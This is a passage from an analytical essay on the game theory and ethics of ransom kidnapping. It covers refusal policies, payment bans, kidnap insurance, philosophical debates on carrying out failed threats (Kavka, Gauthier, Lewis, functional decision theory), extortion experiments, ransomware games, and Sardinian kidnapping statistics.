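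Argentina also shows how one victim's pledge can endanger another. When the government refused to bargain, guerrillas turned to company executives. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* reports that the kidnappers of the businessman Jorge Born received $60 million in 1975. Jenkins notes that the Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million. Protecting one target can also shift the threat to another. According to Sandler and Arce, when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping.

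Jenkins disagrees with Brandt and colleagues less than it seems. He accepts that there is some evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping, and he thinks it is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Both positions can be right if kidnappers learn from the ransoms they see others collect but largely ignore what governments announce. In practice, a pledge would then have little effect until a long record of refusals had made it believable, and hostages would suffer while governments built that record.

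### What refusing costs the hostages

Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point found in a 2015 study, cited by Jenkins, that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western ones. The groups' hostility to the United States must explain part of this difference, so the policy can't be the only cause.

If concessions lead to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, a country that never made concessions would avoid roughly 39 to 47 percent of the kidnappings it would otherwise suffer. Refusing would reduce total hostage deaths only if it made each hostage less than 1.64 to 1.87 times as likely to die. If refusing really does make death four times as likely, it would more than double the number of hostages who die.

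This comparison covers only hostages. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy, and a large ransom could lead to more deaths than the kidnapping itself. But the comparison shows that a policy can greatly reduce kidnapping and still leave more hostages dead.

Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, asks which rule people would choose before they knew whether anyone would kidnap them. She imagines a country where kidnappers want only money, nearly always release hostages after payment, and almost certainly kill them otherwise. A ban on negotiating might then prevent most kidnappings, and someone trying to maximise total welfare would probably support it. Finkelstein thinks that people choosing for themselves might not, because they would want to keep the chance of being ransomed if they were kidnapped, however unlikely that was.

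For someone who cares only about survival, the choice depends on how many kidnappings the ban prevents. If the risk of death were 90 percent after a refusal and 5 percent after payment, the ban would have to prevent more than about 94 percent of kidnappings to make that person safer. Someone who also wanted to avoid captivity or the cost of the ransom would accept a ban that prevented somewhat fewer.

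Finkelstein adds that the state could instead deter kidnappers with heavier punishments and leave families free to pay. This doesn't fit her example well, because she assumes the police there rarely catch anyone. If the chance of capture is 2 percent, a punishment as bad for the kidnapper as losing 1,000 deters him only as much as a certain loss of 20. Deterrence rises in proportion to the punishment, but prison sentences can only get so long, and a kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has less reason to spare a witness.

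### Banning payments and freezing assets

The state can try to commit a family to refusing a ransom demand by punishing those who pay. In the example at the start of this section, the family needed to face a penalty worth more than 400. If the authorities discovered only one payment in ten, the punishment would have to be worth more than 4,000, over three times what the family would lose if the hostage died.

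Few prosecutors would want to impose anything like that on people who had just rescued a relative, so the law's threat against the family has the same weakness as the kidnapper's. In the United States, officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could be prosecuted for paying. The Justice Department has said it never considered prosecuting them, and President Obama confirmed in June 2015 that the government would not prosecute families.

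Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, but according to Jenkins the bans had little apparent effect. He thinks such laws might simply drive negotiations underground, which would make it harder for the police to follow the money or find the hostage.

Freezing a family's assets avoids the need to punish anyone. A 1991 Italian law had the authorities freeze the property of a hostage's close relatives. A freeze can deter a kidnapper even if the family can still raise some money. In Selten's example, it does so if the family can raise no more than 250 from friends and hidden savings and the kidnapper knows this before he acts.

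A kidnapper who doesn't know about the freeze on the family's assets may take a hostage and demand more than the family can find. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting families' ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings but may have unintended effects on deaths and the length of captivity. A kidnapper who expects the family to get around the freeze has reason to wait, while one who would release the hostage only for a high price may decide to kill the hostage.

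Bans are easier to enforce against organisations because they keep accounts and can pay fines without arousing much sympathy. North Carolina and Florida have banned state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware demands. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would ban payments by public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure.

How well these bans deter attacks depends on whether attackers choose their victims. A gang that studies each target can avoid a hospital that isn't allowed to pay and attack a private company instead, as the guerrillas in Argentina did. A gang that sends the same program to thousands of addresses may still hit the hospital, and the ban then prevents the hospital from buying its files back. A hospital with good backups doesn't need to commit in advance, since it would prefer to refuse anyway.

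### Insurance

Kidnap insurance seems to be the opposite of a commitment not to pay, since it gives the family more money to pay with. Fink and Pingle (2012), in *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes*, study its effects in a model where the kidnapper and the family both follow their own interests and know everything relevant about each other. The family dislikes risk, so it will pay a premium to avoid having to find a large ransom.

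They find that a family should insure itself fully if buying insurance doesn't make a kidnapping more likely. If it does, the family should buy only partial cover, because a smaller payout makes it a less attractive target. An insurance market can survive if the added risk isn't too great.

Insurance could raise or lower the number of deaths. It lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill and would therefore reject what an uninsured family could afford. The kidnapper who feared a witness, for instance, would release his hostage only for 650 or more, so a family that could raise just 400 would lose the hostage unless it was insured. But if insurance attracts more kidnappers, more people are at risk of being kidnapped and killed.

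For example, suppose there are 100 kidnappings a year and no family is insured. In ten of them, the kidnappers demand more than the family can pay and kill the hostage. Of the other 90 hostages, 4 percent die from illness or accidents, bringing the total to 13.6 deaths. If every family is insured and can meet every demand, only the 4 percent risk remains, which means four deaths. Insurance then saves lives unless it raises the number of kidnappings above 340 a year. If a smaller share of kidnappers held out for high ransoms, a much smaller increase in kidnappings would cancel the benefit.

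In the 2012 version of their paper, Fink and Pingle wrote that insurance "will reduce" deaths if it doesn't increase the risk of kidnapping too much. They changed this to "may reduce" in the version published in *Public Choice*. The weaker claim seems right, since the result depends on how many kidnappers are willing to kill and how many more kidnappers the insurance attracts.

Insurers can also limit ransoms in ways a family can't. By the 1990s, according to Jenkins, each kidnap insurer kept its own team of specialists, and the team at one security firm, Kroll, handled a new kidnapping about every two weeks. The Economist credits such negotiators with getting hostages back safely and keeping costs down, whereas the Argentine companies of the 1970s panicked and agreed to huge sums. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* describes insurers' measures as ways to make a crime harder to commit,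 less costly to the victim or less profitable for the criminal.

An insurer that handles many kidnappings has a reason to refuse a quick, high payment even when the hostage's family would gladly make it, because the next kidnapper may hear how much was paid. The insurer can therefore commit to hard bargaining more credibly than the family can. Unlike a government that has pledged never to concede, it can still pay in the end, so the kidnapper has a reason to keep the hostage alive during the negotiation.

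## Is it ever rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

In the three-move game, a kidnapper who kills after a refusal ends up 50 worse off than one who releases the hostage. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the killing, whatever he intended beforehand. This conclusion assumes that a rational person judges each act only by what will follow from it and gives no weight to plans he made earlier. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this assumption separability and rejected it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

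Separability is easy to accept in everyday cases. Someone who has paid to see a bad film gains nothing by staying to the end. But a plan to kill the hostage if the family refuses can affect the family's decision before anyone carries it out, and a kidnapper known to have such a plan could collect 500.

Philosophers who debate this question usually set aside reputation and binding devices, and assume that bluffing won't work. In the kidnapper's case, this means that the family can tell what he intends, no forfeit or guard binds him to carry out the threat, and he will never kidnap again.

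### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a defender who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely deter the attacker, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka's example is a nuclear power whose rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies.

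He concluded that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to do, because the intention may prevent a disaster, in which case the act never happens. He also thought that a rational and good person can't form such an intention, and that it can therefore be right for that person to try to corrupt himself until he can.

The kidnapper can't use the moral part of this argument, because he intends to kill for money, not to prevent an attack. Uruguay's position in 1970 was closer to that of Kavka's defender, though far fewer lives were at stake than Kavka had in mind. American officials urged Uruguay to threaten to execute Tupamaro prisoners if Dan Mitrione died.

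The problem of forming the intention arises for anyone, good or bad. For the kidnapper, the argument is:

1. A rational person can't intend an act that he believes he will have conclusive reasons not to do.
2. After a refusal, the kidnapper will have conclusive reasons not to kill, and he knows this in advance.
3. So he can't rationally intend to kill after a refusal, even though the intention would earn him 500.

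A kidnapper who can't carry out his threat might still turn himself into someone who can. Kavka gives the example of a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang, knowing that joining may make him a deliberate killer. A kidnapper who did the same might acquire the temper that Selten's model assumes.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) showed that the difficulty doesn't depend on threats. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money arrives in the morning, so you never have to drink it. You may not use hypnosis or give yourself a new reason to drink by making a bet.

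By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this at midnight, Kavka thinks you will find it extremely difficult or impossible to intend to drink. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* gives a related reason, which is that you expect to have no motive the next day that could explain your drinking it. Similarly, a kidnapper can't make himself intend to kill by repeating "I will do it".

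### Gauthier's change of mind

The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that a rational person can't intend an irrational act, but he used this to defend the act. His argument appeared in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), and MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets it out in steps. Applied to the kidnapper, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to form the intention from which one expects to gain most.
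2. The kidnapper expects to gain most by intending to kill after a refusal.
3. It is rational to form an intention only if it would be rational to act on it.
4. So it is rational for him to kill after a refusal, provided he allowed for that possibility when he formed the intention.

Suppose a sincere threat would work 20 percent of the time and a bluff never would. The intention to carry out the threat is then worth 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 50, or 60, and the kidnapper should form it whenever the chance of success is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 20 percent, the family will refuse four times out of five, and on Gauthier's 1984 view he should then kill, although doing so leaves him 50 worse off.

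Parfit (2001) describes Gauthier as revising the usual theory of self-interest so that we aim to benefit ourselves through our dispositions, not our acts. MacIntosh reports Mark Vorobej's objection that the best disposition changes once deterrence has failed. The kidnapper does best to be disposed to kill the hostage before the family answers, but to be disposed to release the hostage after it refuses. So even someone who acts on the best disposition should release the hostage. Gauthier could reply that the kidnapper should be someone who sticks to his original disposition, but after a refusal the kidnapper would do better to lose that trait too.

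In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up his defence of carrying out a single failed threat. He now held that a person should keep a commitment if doing so leaves them at least as well off as if they had never made it, even if they could do better by breaking it. If keeping it would leave them worse off, the commitment has proved foolish and they should do whatever is best now. A kidnapper who kills the hostage after a refusal gets −50, but would have had 0 if he had never made the threat, so he should release the hostage.

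Gauthier's main example of a commitment worth keeping concerns two farmers. One needs help with his harvest next week, and the other needs help the week after. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by not returning the favour. Gauthier thinks he should return it anyway, because he is still better off than if each had harvested alone. He also thinks you should drink the toxin, since $1 million and a day's illness are better than neither. You would presumably let someone tie you up overnight with a tube of toxin in your mouth if that would win the money, and deciding to drink is less unpleasant. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that this fails because intending to drink can be rational without making it rational to drink.

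If Gauthier's 1994 test is right, it helps the kidnapper with his promise to release the hostage rather than his threat to kill. In the earlier case where the hostage has seen his face, killing after a refusal is worth −340 to him. If the family pays 1,000 in advance, releasing the hostage is worth −200 and killing is worth 460. If he considered only the consequences after payment, he would kill, so the family doesn't pay and he ends up with −340. On Gauthier's test he would release the hostage, because −200 is better than the −340 he would have had without the promise. A family that knew he reasoned this way could safely pay him any ransom of 650 or more.

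Gauthier still thought that carrying out a failed threat could be rational as part of a policy. Suppose a kidnapper has collected 500 from each of nine families, and the tenth refuses. Killing the hostage would leave him 50 worse off, but he would be 4,450 better off than if he had never adopted a policy of making threats and carrying them out. Gauthier's test then supports the killing even if no later family would hear of it. If killing left him 5,000 worse off, he would lose more than he had gained from the policy, and he should release the hostage. Gauthier called threats of this kind "apocalyptic" and concluded that a rational person can't sincerely make them.

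One can object that the kidnapper already has the 4,500, whether he kills or not. The same objection applies to the farmer, who has already had his neighbour's help. In a later paper, MacIntosh argued that both of Gauthier's theories ultimately imply the same thing as the standard one, that neither threats nor promises of this kind are rational. He thinks a person who would gain from an intention should first change his aims so that acting on it serves the new ones. If the kidnapper came to value revenge at more than 50, he would have a good reason to kill. His threat would then be a warning, and the difficulty would be changing what he wanted.

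### Lewis and McClennen

In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Gauthier's 1984 claim that the intention and the act must be rational together. Lewis argued that forming an intention today and acting on it tomorrow are different acts, and that each should be judged on its own merits. The kidnapper can therefore be right to form an intention worth 60 and wrong to carry out a killing that leaves him 50 worse off. On this view, a rational person may turn himself into someone who then acts irrationally, like the man who takes the drug in Parfit's robbery.

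Lewis considered the reply that forming the intention to carry out a threat might mean giving oneself a desire to do so, which would make the act rational. He answered that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire didn't fit with the person's other desires. This is also a problem for MacIntosh's solution if the kidnapper gives himself a desire to kill but keeps all his other desires.

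For a single kidnapping, Lewis's view seems the most convincing. It explains why the kidnapper would like to be someone who kills after a refusal, without treating the killing as a good idea. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) describes an influential 1950s view of nuclear strategy that similarly separated the threat from the act. On that view, using the weapons in a full-scale exchange would be suicidal and so irrational, but seriously threatening to use them could be entirely rational.

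Lewis doubted that the paradox applied to real nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, a commander couldn't know that retaliation was useless, because it might disarm the enemy or help stop the war. A kidnapper usually has a much clearer idea of what killing the hostage would achieve. If he isn't sure the refusal is final, he has a reason to keep the hostage alive.

McClennen distinguished three ways of dealing with a plan that one will later want to abandon. A myopic kidnapper takes a hostage, fully expecting to kill after a refusal, and then changes his mind. A sophisticated one sees this coming, so he either stays at home or pays for a device that binds him. A resolute one makes the plan and sticks to it. The case for being resolute is:

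1. The kidnapper expects more from a plan to kill after a refusal than from any plan that leaves him free to reconsider.
2. He can carry out the plan simply by sticking to his decision, without paying for a forfeit or a guard.
3. It is irrational to settle for a worse plan when a better one is available.
4. So he should adopt the plan and, if the family refuses, carry it out.

Critics doubt the second premise because they think a past decision gives someone no reason to act once he sees no other reason to follow it. Being resolute is easier to defend in the toxin case, where the person who drinks has the million dollars. A kidnapper whose threat has failed has gained nothing from his resolve, and killing the hostage would only add to his losses.

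### When the family is resolute too

If a kidnapper can be resolute about carrying out threats, a family can be just as resolute about ignoring them. Suppose that when a family refuses to pay, a flexible kidnapper releases the hostage and a resolute one kills the hostage. A flexible family pays only if it expects the kidnapper to kill the hostage after a refusal, while a resolute family never pays.

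| Kidnapper | Family | Kidnapper's payoff | Family's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Flexible | 500 | −500 |
| Flexible | Resolute | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | Resolute | −50 | −1,200 |

A kidnapper gains by being resolute only if the family takes his resolve into account when deciding whether to pay. If the family will refuse regardless, he does better to be flexible. Likewise, the family's resolve protects it only if he considers it before deciding whether to kidnap or kill. If he would kill after a refusal however resolute the family is, the family does better to pay. So a defence of resolute threats also defends resolute refusals, and it doesn't settle which side should give way. Gauthier accepted that the rational response to threats might be a policy of resisting them, and thought that in a world of fully rational people, threats might never be rational.

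Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a policy of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under their theory, a person should choose as if she were determining the result of her decision procedure wherever anyone uses it, including when someone else works through it to predict her.

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1 million, and the blackmailer can't stop the program once she has started it. She can predict the victim's response perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who receives the demand and thinks only about what happens next will pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares say the victim should refuse, because the blackmailer never sends a demand to someone who would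 refuse it.

Whether refusing is the better policy depends heavily on how well the threatener predicts who would pay. If the blackmailer is equally likely to misjudge people who would pay and people who wouldn't, refusing is better only if her predictions are right more than 99.9 percent of the time. For a family facing a ransom of 500 and a kidnapper who will certainly kill if they refuse, a loss of 1,200, the threshold is about 71 percent. Refusing is harder to justify when the ransom is small compared with the harm.

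Yudkowsky and Soares's other blackmail case doesn't involve a threat. A homeowner has heard that termites may have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the house has termites writes to ask her for $1,000, but only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should refuse, because paying would be a sign that the house was sound but wouldn't get rid of any termites. A hostage's family can't dismiss a demand so easily, because refusing may cause the hostage's death.

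The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that someone already being blackmailed does better by paying. People known to refuse may face less blackmail, but that doesn't help someone who has already received a demand. William MacAskill gave a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two boxes, and you know that the left one contains a bomb that will kill you and that taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who almost never makes a mistake put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, you should take the left box, because people who would take it almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong when you know the bomb is there.

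Defenders can answer that the predictor errs so rarely that someone prepared to take the left box will nearly always save $100. But Lewis's distinction applies here too. A person may benefit from being disposed to take the left box and still be wrong to take it when it contains a bomb. Likewise, a family may benefit from being known to refuse ransoms and still do better to pay once a kidnapper has taken a hostage and is certain to kill if refused.

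The theory could also give the kidnapper the same kind of reason to kill after a refusal, if families could predict him accurately and paid only kidnappers who would kill. If both sides reasoned this way, each would want the other to adjust, and they couldn't both succeed.

### Doubts about backward induction

Even someone who accepts separability may doubt backward induction, because it requires the family to remain confident that the kidnapper is rational. In Selten's model, a kidnapper whom everyone knew to be rational wouldn't take a hostage, because he would expect no ransom. A family that receives a ransom demand therefore has evidence that the kidnapper isn't rational or has misjudged them.

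Rasmusen (2009), in *A Paradox of Sequential Rationality*, gives a game with a similar structure. A player can take a safe payoff of 2, or make a risky move and threaten the other player. If she gives in, he gets 3. If she doesn't, he can carry out the threat and leave both of them with nothing, though he would do better not to. By backward induction, he should take the 2. But if he makes the threat and then gives up the 2, the other player may doubt that he is rational. If she gives in because of that doubt, his apparently irrational move gets him 3 instead of 2.

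The economist Ken Binmore argued in the 1980s that backward induction relies on predicting how rational players would behave after moves that rational players would never make. Philip Reny showed that in many games, certain moves make it impossible for the players to keep sharing the belief that everyone is rational. Rosenthal likewise thought that after a move inconsistent with any equilibrium, the model lacks the information needed to say what the next player should do.

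Still, an unexpected kidnapping may not be enough to make the family pay, because the kidnapper may have wrongly expected payment without being willing to lose 50 by killing. Suppose 1 percent of potential kidnappers would carry out the threat, and all of them take hostages. If 1 percent of the others also take hostages by mistake, the chance that the family faces someone who would kill is about 50 percent, which is above the 5/12 at which it would pay 500. If 5 percent of the others do, the chance is only about 17 percent and the family should refuse.

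The family may also doubt the kidnapper even if the kidnapper makes no surprising move. Rosenthal asked people to imagine choosing between a guaranteed sum and letting an anonymous stranger decide. The stranger could give them $1 million and herself $1, or leave both with nothing. They knew she was very sensible, but nearly everyone would have accepted a guaranteed sum below $1 million. Similarly, a family with only a slight doubt about the kidnapper may pay a small ransom.

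These doubts can explain why the family pays, but they don't give the kidnapper a reason to kill. He moves last, so he doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. Killing gives him −50 and not killing gives him 0, so killing is the worse choice even if everything he has done so far has made him look mad.

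## What do people do in experiments and in real kidnappings?

Backward induction implies that nobody should pay to punish a person whose decision is already final. In experiments, people often do it anyway, though less often than they threaten to. Some kidnappers also kill their hostages, but most hostages come home.

### Turning down money

The responder in an ultimatum game is in much the same position as a kidnapper who has received a low offer. Rejecting it costs him money and can't change what the other player has done. A responder who cared only about money would accept 5 cents out of $10, so the proposer should offer no more than that.

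Levine's *Does Economic Theory Fail?* reports the results of a 1991 experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which Americans divided $10. The results are from the tenth round, after the players had faced nine other people.

| Offer | Number of offers | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 13 | 0% |
| $4 to $4.75 | 11 | 27% |
| $3 or less | 3 | 66% |

Proposers earned the most on average by offering half. Someone who offered about $4.40 kept $5.60 in 73 percent of cases, for an average of $4.09, which is less than the safe $5 from offering half. The family in Selten's model pays the full demand for the same reason.

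But the rejections rise more steeply than Selten's rule allows. If we treat $5 as the demand, since nobody turned it down, a 27 percent rejection rate at $4 would require a to be 1.35, when it can't exceed 1. The same rate at $4.75 would require 5.4. With only 14 offers below half, chance could account for the difference, but if real kidnappers react this strongly to small shortfalls, they can ask for more. Suppose the risk of execution in the main example rose by 2/D instead of 0.5/D for each unit the family held back, until execution was certain. The family would then pay demands of up to 1,000 in full, rather than up to 500.

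People don't always punish an unequal result. In a game called Best Shot, both players benefit from whichever contribution is larger. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best to contribute $3.28, which gives each of them a benefit of $3.70. The first player then gains $3.70 and the second gains 42 cents. The second could punish the first by giving up the 42 cents and contributing nothing, leaving both with nothing. Vesna Prasnikar and Roth ran the game in 1992 with players who knew each other's payoffs, and in the last eight of the ten rounds the first player never contributed. This probably wouldn't have lasted if second players had often refused to contribute. So the willingness to punish seems to depend on how an unequal result comes about as well as on the amounts.

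### Threats in writing

Ultimatum responders usually make no threat beforehand. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson studied 103 pairs of students in Stockholm and let some players send one. One player, the seller, could invest 60 Swedish kronor, about $7 at the time, to create 100. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and the seller could accept or leave both with nothing from the deal. Rejecting the offer wouldn't recover the 60, so a seller who cared only about money would accept almost any offer. He would therefore expect a low offer and not invest.

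Each pair played once and anonymously. In some pairs the seller could send a message with the investment, and in others the buyer could send one before the seller decided.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Seller's average profit | −13 | −6 | +9 |

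Of the 21 sellers who invested and could write, nine threatened to reject any offer below the split they had suggested. Four buyers complied and five offered less. Only one of the five sellers who received a lower offer carried out the threat. Another, who had threatened to reject anything under 80, accepted 30. In contrast, buyers kept all ten of the explicit promises that preceded an investment.

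The sellers seem to have trusted their own threats too much. Many more of them invested when they could write, but they still lost money on average. The Red Brigades may have made a similar mistake with Aldo Moro.

Five challenged threats are too few to give a reliable rate. If the true rate were 43 percent, as in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, at most one of the five would still be carried out about 29 percent of the time.

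Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference between threats and promises by assuming that people dislike both unequal results and going back on their word. Let L be what it costs a seller, in kronor, to break his word, and let m be how much he minds each krona by which he ends up behind the buyer. The highest offer he can credibly threaten to reject, as long as it is below the fair one of 80, is

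(L + 100m)/(1 + 2m).

Suppose L is 30. A seller who doesn't mind being behind (m = 0) would accept any offer if he had made no threat, but after making one he can hold out for 30. A seller with m = 1 would reject offers below 33 even without a threat, and making one raises his minimum only to 43. Each extra krona is worth more to him because it also narrows the gap between him and the buyer, so he needs fewer kronor to make up for breaking his word. For a buyer who dislikes being far ahead, though, fairness is another reason to keep a promise to share.

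In this game the weaker party makes the threat. Ellingsen and Johannesson note that a kidnapper threatens from the stronger position, and they leave that case open. Under their assumptions, his threat would be even weaker if he dislikes being ahead. Killing after a refusal leaves him at −50 and the family at −1,200, a gap of 1,150. If each unit of that gap bothers him as much as losing 0.25, killing is as bad for him as losing about 338, so he would kill to keep his word only if breaking it were worse for him than that. A kidnapper who resents the family's wealth may not feel that he is ahead.

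### Extortion over many rounds

In *Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011), pairs played 15 rounds. In each round, one player demanded money, the other complied or refused, and the first could punish a refusal. The players knew when the game would end, so by the chain-store argument no one should have punished or paid. But most victims complied, and hardly any refused every demand. The extorters punished more often and more severely as they gained experience.

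Victims either ignored the punishments or became less willing to pay. This fits poorly with the theory of reputation, in which punishing is worthwhile because it makes later payments more likely. An extorter who cared only about later payments would also have less and less reason to punish as the fifteenth round approached.

Bolle and colleagues find that the behaviour fits "linear spite", meaning that a person will give up a fixed amount for each dollar the other side loses. In the three-move game, a kidnapper who would pay just over 4 cents to cost the family a dollar kills after any refusal. He does so even if he expected the refusal, whereas the angry kidnapper described by Dufwenberg and colleagues kills only if he had expected to get paid. The spiteful kidnapper's threat is therefore really a warning about what he will want to do if the family refuses.

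In a similar experiment in Rome with 171 people, victims gave up much less. In *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests*, Andrighetto and Grieco (2020) put one extorter and two victims in each group for ten rounds. Victims earned tokens by answering quiz questions, the extorter demanded some of the tokens, and each victim chose how much to hand over. The extorter could then remove up to three questions from a victim's next quiz, spending 10 tokens on each. Besides losing those tokens, he had less to take in the next round, because a victim with fewer questions could earn less.

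Extorters demanded between 32 and 48 percent of the victims' earnings, depending on the version of the game, and victims paid about a third of the amount demanded. Andrighetto and Grieco say punishment occurred in less than 30 percent of cases, although their counts come to about 34 percent. Each question removed was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the share of the next demand that the victim paid.

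Nobody could punish in the last round, because there was no next quiz to shorten. Victims still handed over 17.5 percent of what the extorters demanded, so fear of punishment can't be the only reason they paid. They were also influenced by what other victims paid. In one version, each victim learned how much the other had paid in the previous round. Victims gave 47 percent of the demand on average when the other had given at least 30 percent, and 23 percent when the other had given less. In that version punishment had no measurable effect. A family might likewise be more willing to pay after hearing that other families paid, even if it learned nothing about the kidnapper.

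### Anger, consistency or reputation?

Reputation can't explain why people punish strangers they will never meet again, as the responders in the ultimatum game and the sellers in Stockholm did. It may explain some of the punishment in Rome, where punishment became rarer as the game went on. It is harder to explain the growing punishment that Bolle and colleagues found by reputation.

There is better evidence that people want to keep their promises than that they want to carry out their threats. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, tested whether people keep promises because they know the other person is counting on them. He found that this couldn't explain the effect of promises, which suggests that people value keeping their word for its own sake. If people felt the same way about threats, more of the Stockholm sellers should have carried theirs out. In Dufwenberg and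 colleagues' experiment, people who made threats did punish more often than others, but probably because people who already meant to punish were more likely to threaten.

That leaves anger or spite as the most likely explanation for most one-off punishment, which supports Selten's decision to attribute the killing to aggression. But the stakes in these experiments were a few dollars, and even then Dufwenberg and colleagues found much less punishment when it cost more. Experiments can't test what people do when punishing someone means years in prison.

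People also aren't very good at designing threats. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a game in which one player offers a wage, the other chooses how hard to work, and the first can punish the second. They compared punishment announced in advance with punishment chosen afterwards. Many players who could commit to a punishment in advance set penalties that gave the other player no good reason to work harder. A kidnapper who commits himself to killing the hostage whether or not the family pays makes the same mistake.

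### A ransomware game

*Coping with Digital Extortion*, by Chen, Wang and Lang, describes a ransomware game in which one attacker faces two organisations. Each organisation first decides whether to buy protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. The attacker sees their choices, then either attacks one organisation and names a ransom, or takes a fixed sum and attacks nobody. If an attack succeeds and the victim doesn't pay, the victim loses its data and the attacker gets nothing.

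Backward induction predicts that the attacker will demand the full value of the data and the victim will pay. The attacker can demand this much because the threat is carried out automatically if the victim refuses, so the execution problem doesn't arise, and because the victim can't make a counter-offer.

The players didn't behave as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues then sent victims messages that urged them to buy protection or refuse ransoms, or told them what other people did. The messages made paying less attractive to victims, but attackers responded by demanding smaller ransoms, and victims went on paying at nearly the same rate. Fining victims for paying and letting them chat with each other didn't lower the rate much either. So a campaign against paying ransoms might reduce criminals' income even if the share of victims who pay hardly changes.

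### Who comes home

The best long record of ransom kidnapping among these studies comes from Sardinia, where the crime goes back more than five hundred years. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, collected the recorded cases from 1960 to 2010 from two books and local newspapers. They analyse the 134 victims who survived and mention 28 deaths separately. Putting the two together gives roughly these results:

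| Outcome | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The kidnappers released the hostage | 121 | 75% |
| The police freed the hostage | 8 | 5% |
| The hostage escaped | 5 | 3% |
| The hostage died | 28 | 17% |

Counting only the survivors would suggest that kidnappers release 90 percent of their hostages. Some of the deaths may have been from illness or accidents, so the share whom kidnappers deliberately killed could be below 17 percent.

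The Sardinian figures give only a range for how often hostages die when nobody pays. Someone paid a ransom for 75 percent of the survivors, so about 34 came home without one. Even if these include everyone who escaped or was freed by the police, the kidnappers released about 21 hostages without a ransom. If nobody paid for the 28 hostages who died, 28 of 62 unpaid cases ended in death, or 45 percent. Leaving out the escapes and rescues would raise this to 57 percent. If some of the 28 families did pay, both percentages are too high.

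This gives a rough upper limit on Selten's a, averaged over the recorded cases. The value of 0.5 in the main example is therefore about the highest that fits the Sardinian record. A much lower value, such as the 0.2 that made kidnapping barely worthwhile, would fit too.

Overall, about one hostage in six died in Sardinia. That is close to the one in eight in the earlier example with two kinds of family, where the kidnapper can't tell what a family would pay. The similarity doesn't prove that the model is right, because hostages could also have died for other reasons, such as kidnappers killing witnesses who had seen their faces.

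### The cases nobody reports

A family that has quietly paid and got its relative back has little reason to tell the police, especially if the police might freeze its property. Families are much more likely to report a kidnapping when the relative has disappeared or died. Detotto and colleagues also warn that their data may miss some very short kidnappings. Recorded cases therefore probably make kidnapping look deadlier than it is and make payment look rarer than it is.

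The error from unreported cases could be large. Suppose Sardinia had one unreported case for every recorded one, and all the unreported cases ended in payment and release. The death rate would fall from 17 percent to under 9 percent, and the share of survivors who were ransomed would rise from 75 to about 89 percent. The 45 percent ceiling on deaths in unpaid cases wouldn't change, because ransom was paid in all the added cases. Cases in which a kidnapper gave up and released the hostage without payment may also go unreported, and including them would lower that ceiling.

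Ransomware offers one of the few direct measures of how often victims go to the police. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues compared Dutch police records with the files of a company that helps victims recover from attacks. Of the company's 55 clients in the Netherlands, 34 (62 percent) had gone to the police. An earlier study of Dutch police reports had found that 21 percent of victims paid. If 38 percent of all victims never went to the police, the share of all victims who paid could be anywhere from 13 percent, if none of the victims who stayed away from the police paid, to 51 percent, if all of them did.

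### Why release takes so long

The Sardinian survivors spent 57 days in captivity on average, and some spent nearly a year. Selten's model allows only a single offer, so it can't account for such long captivities.

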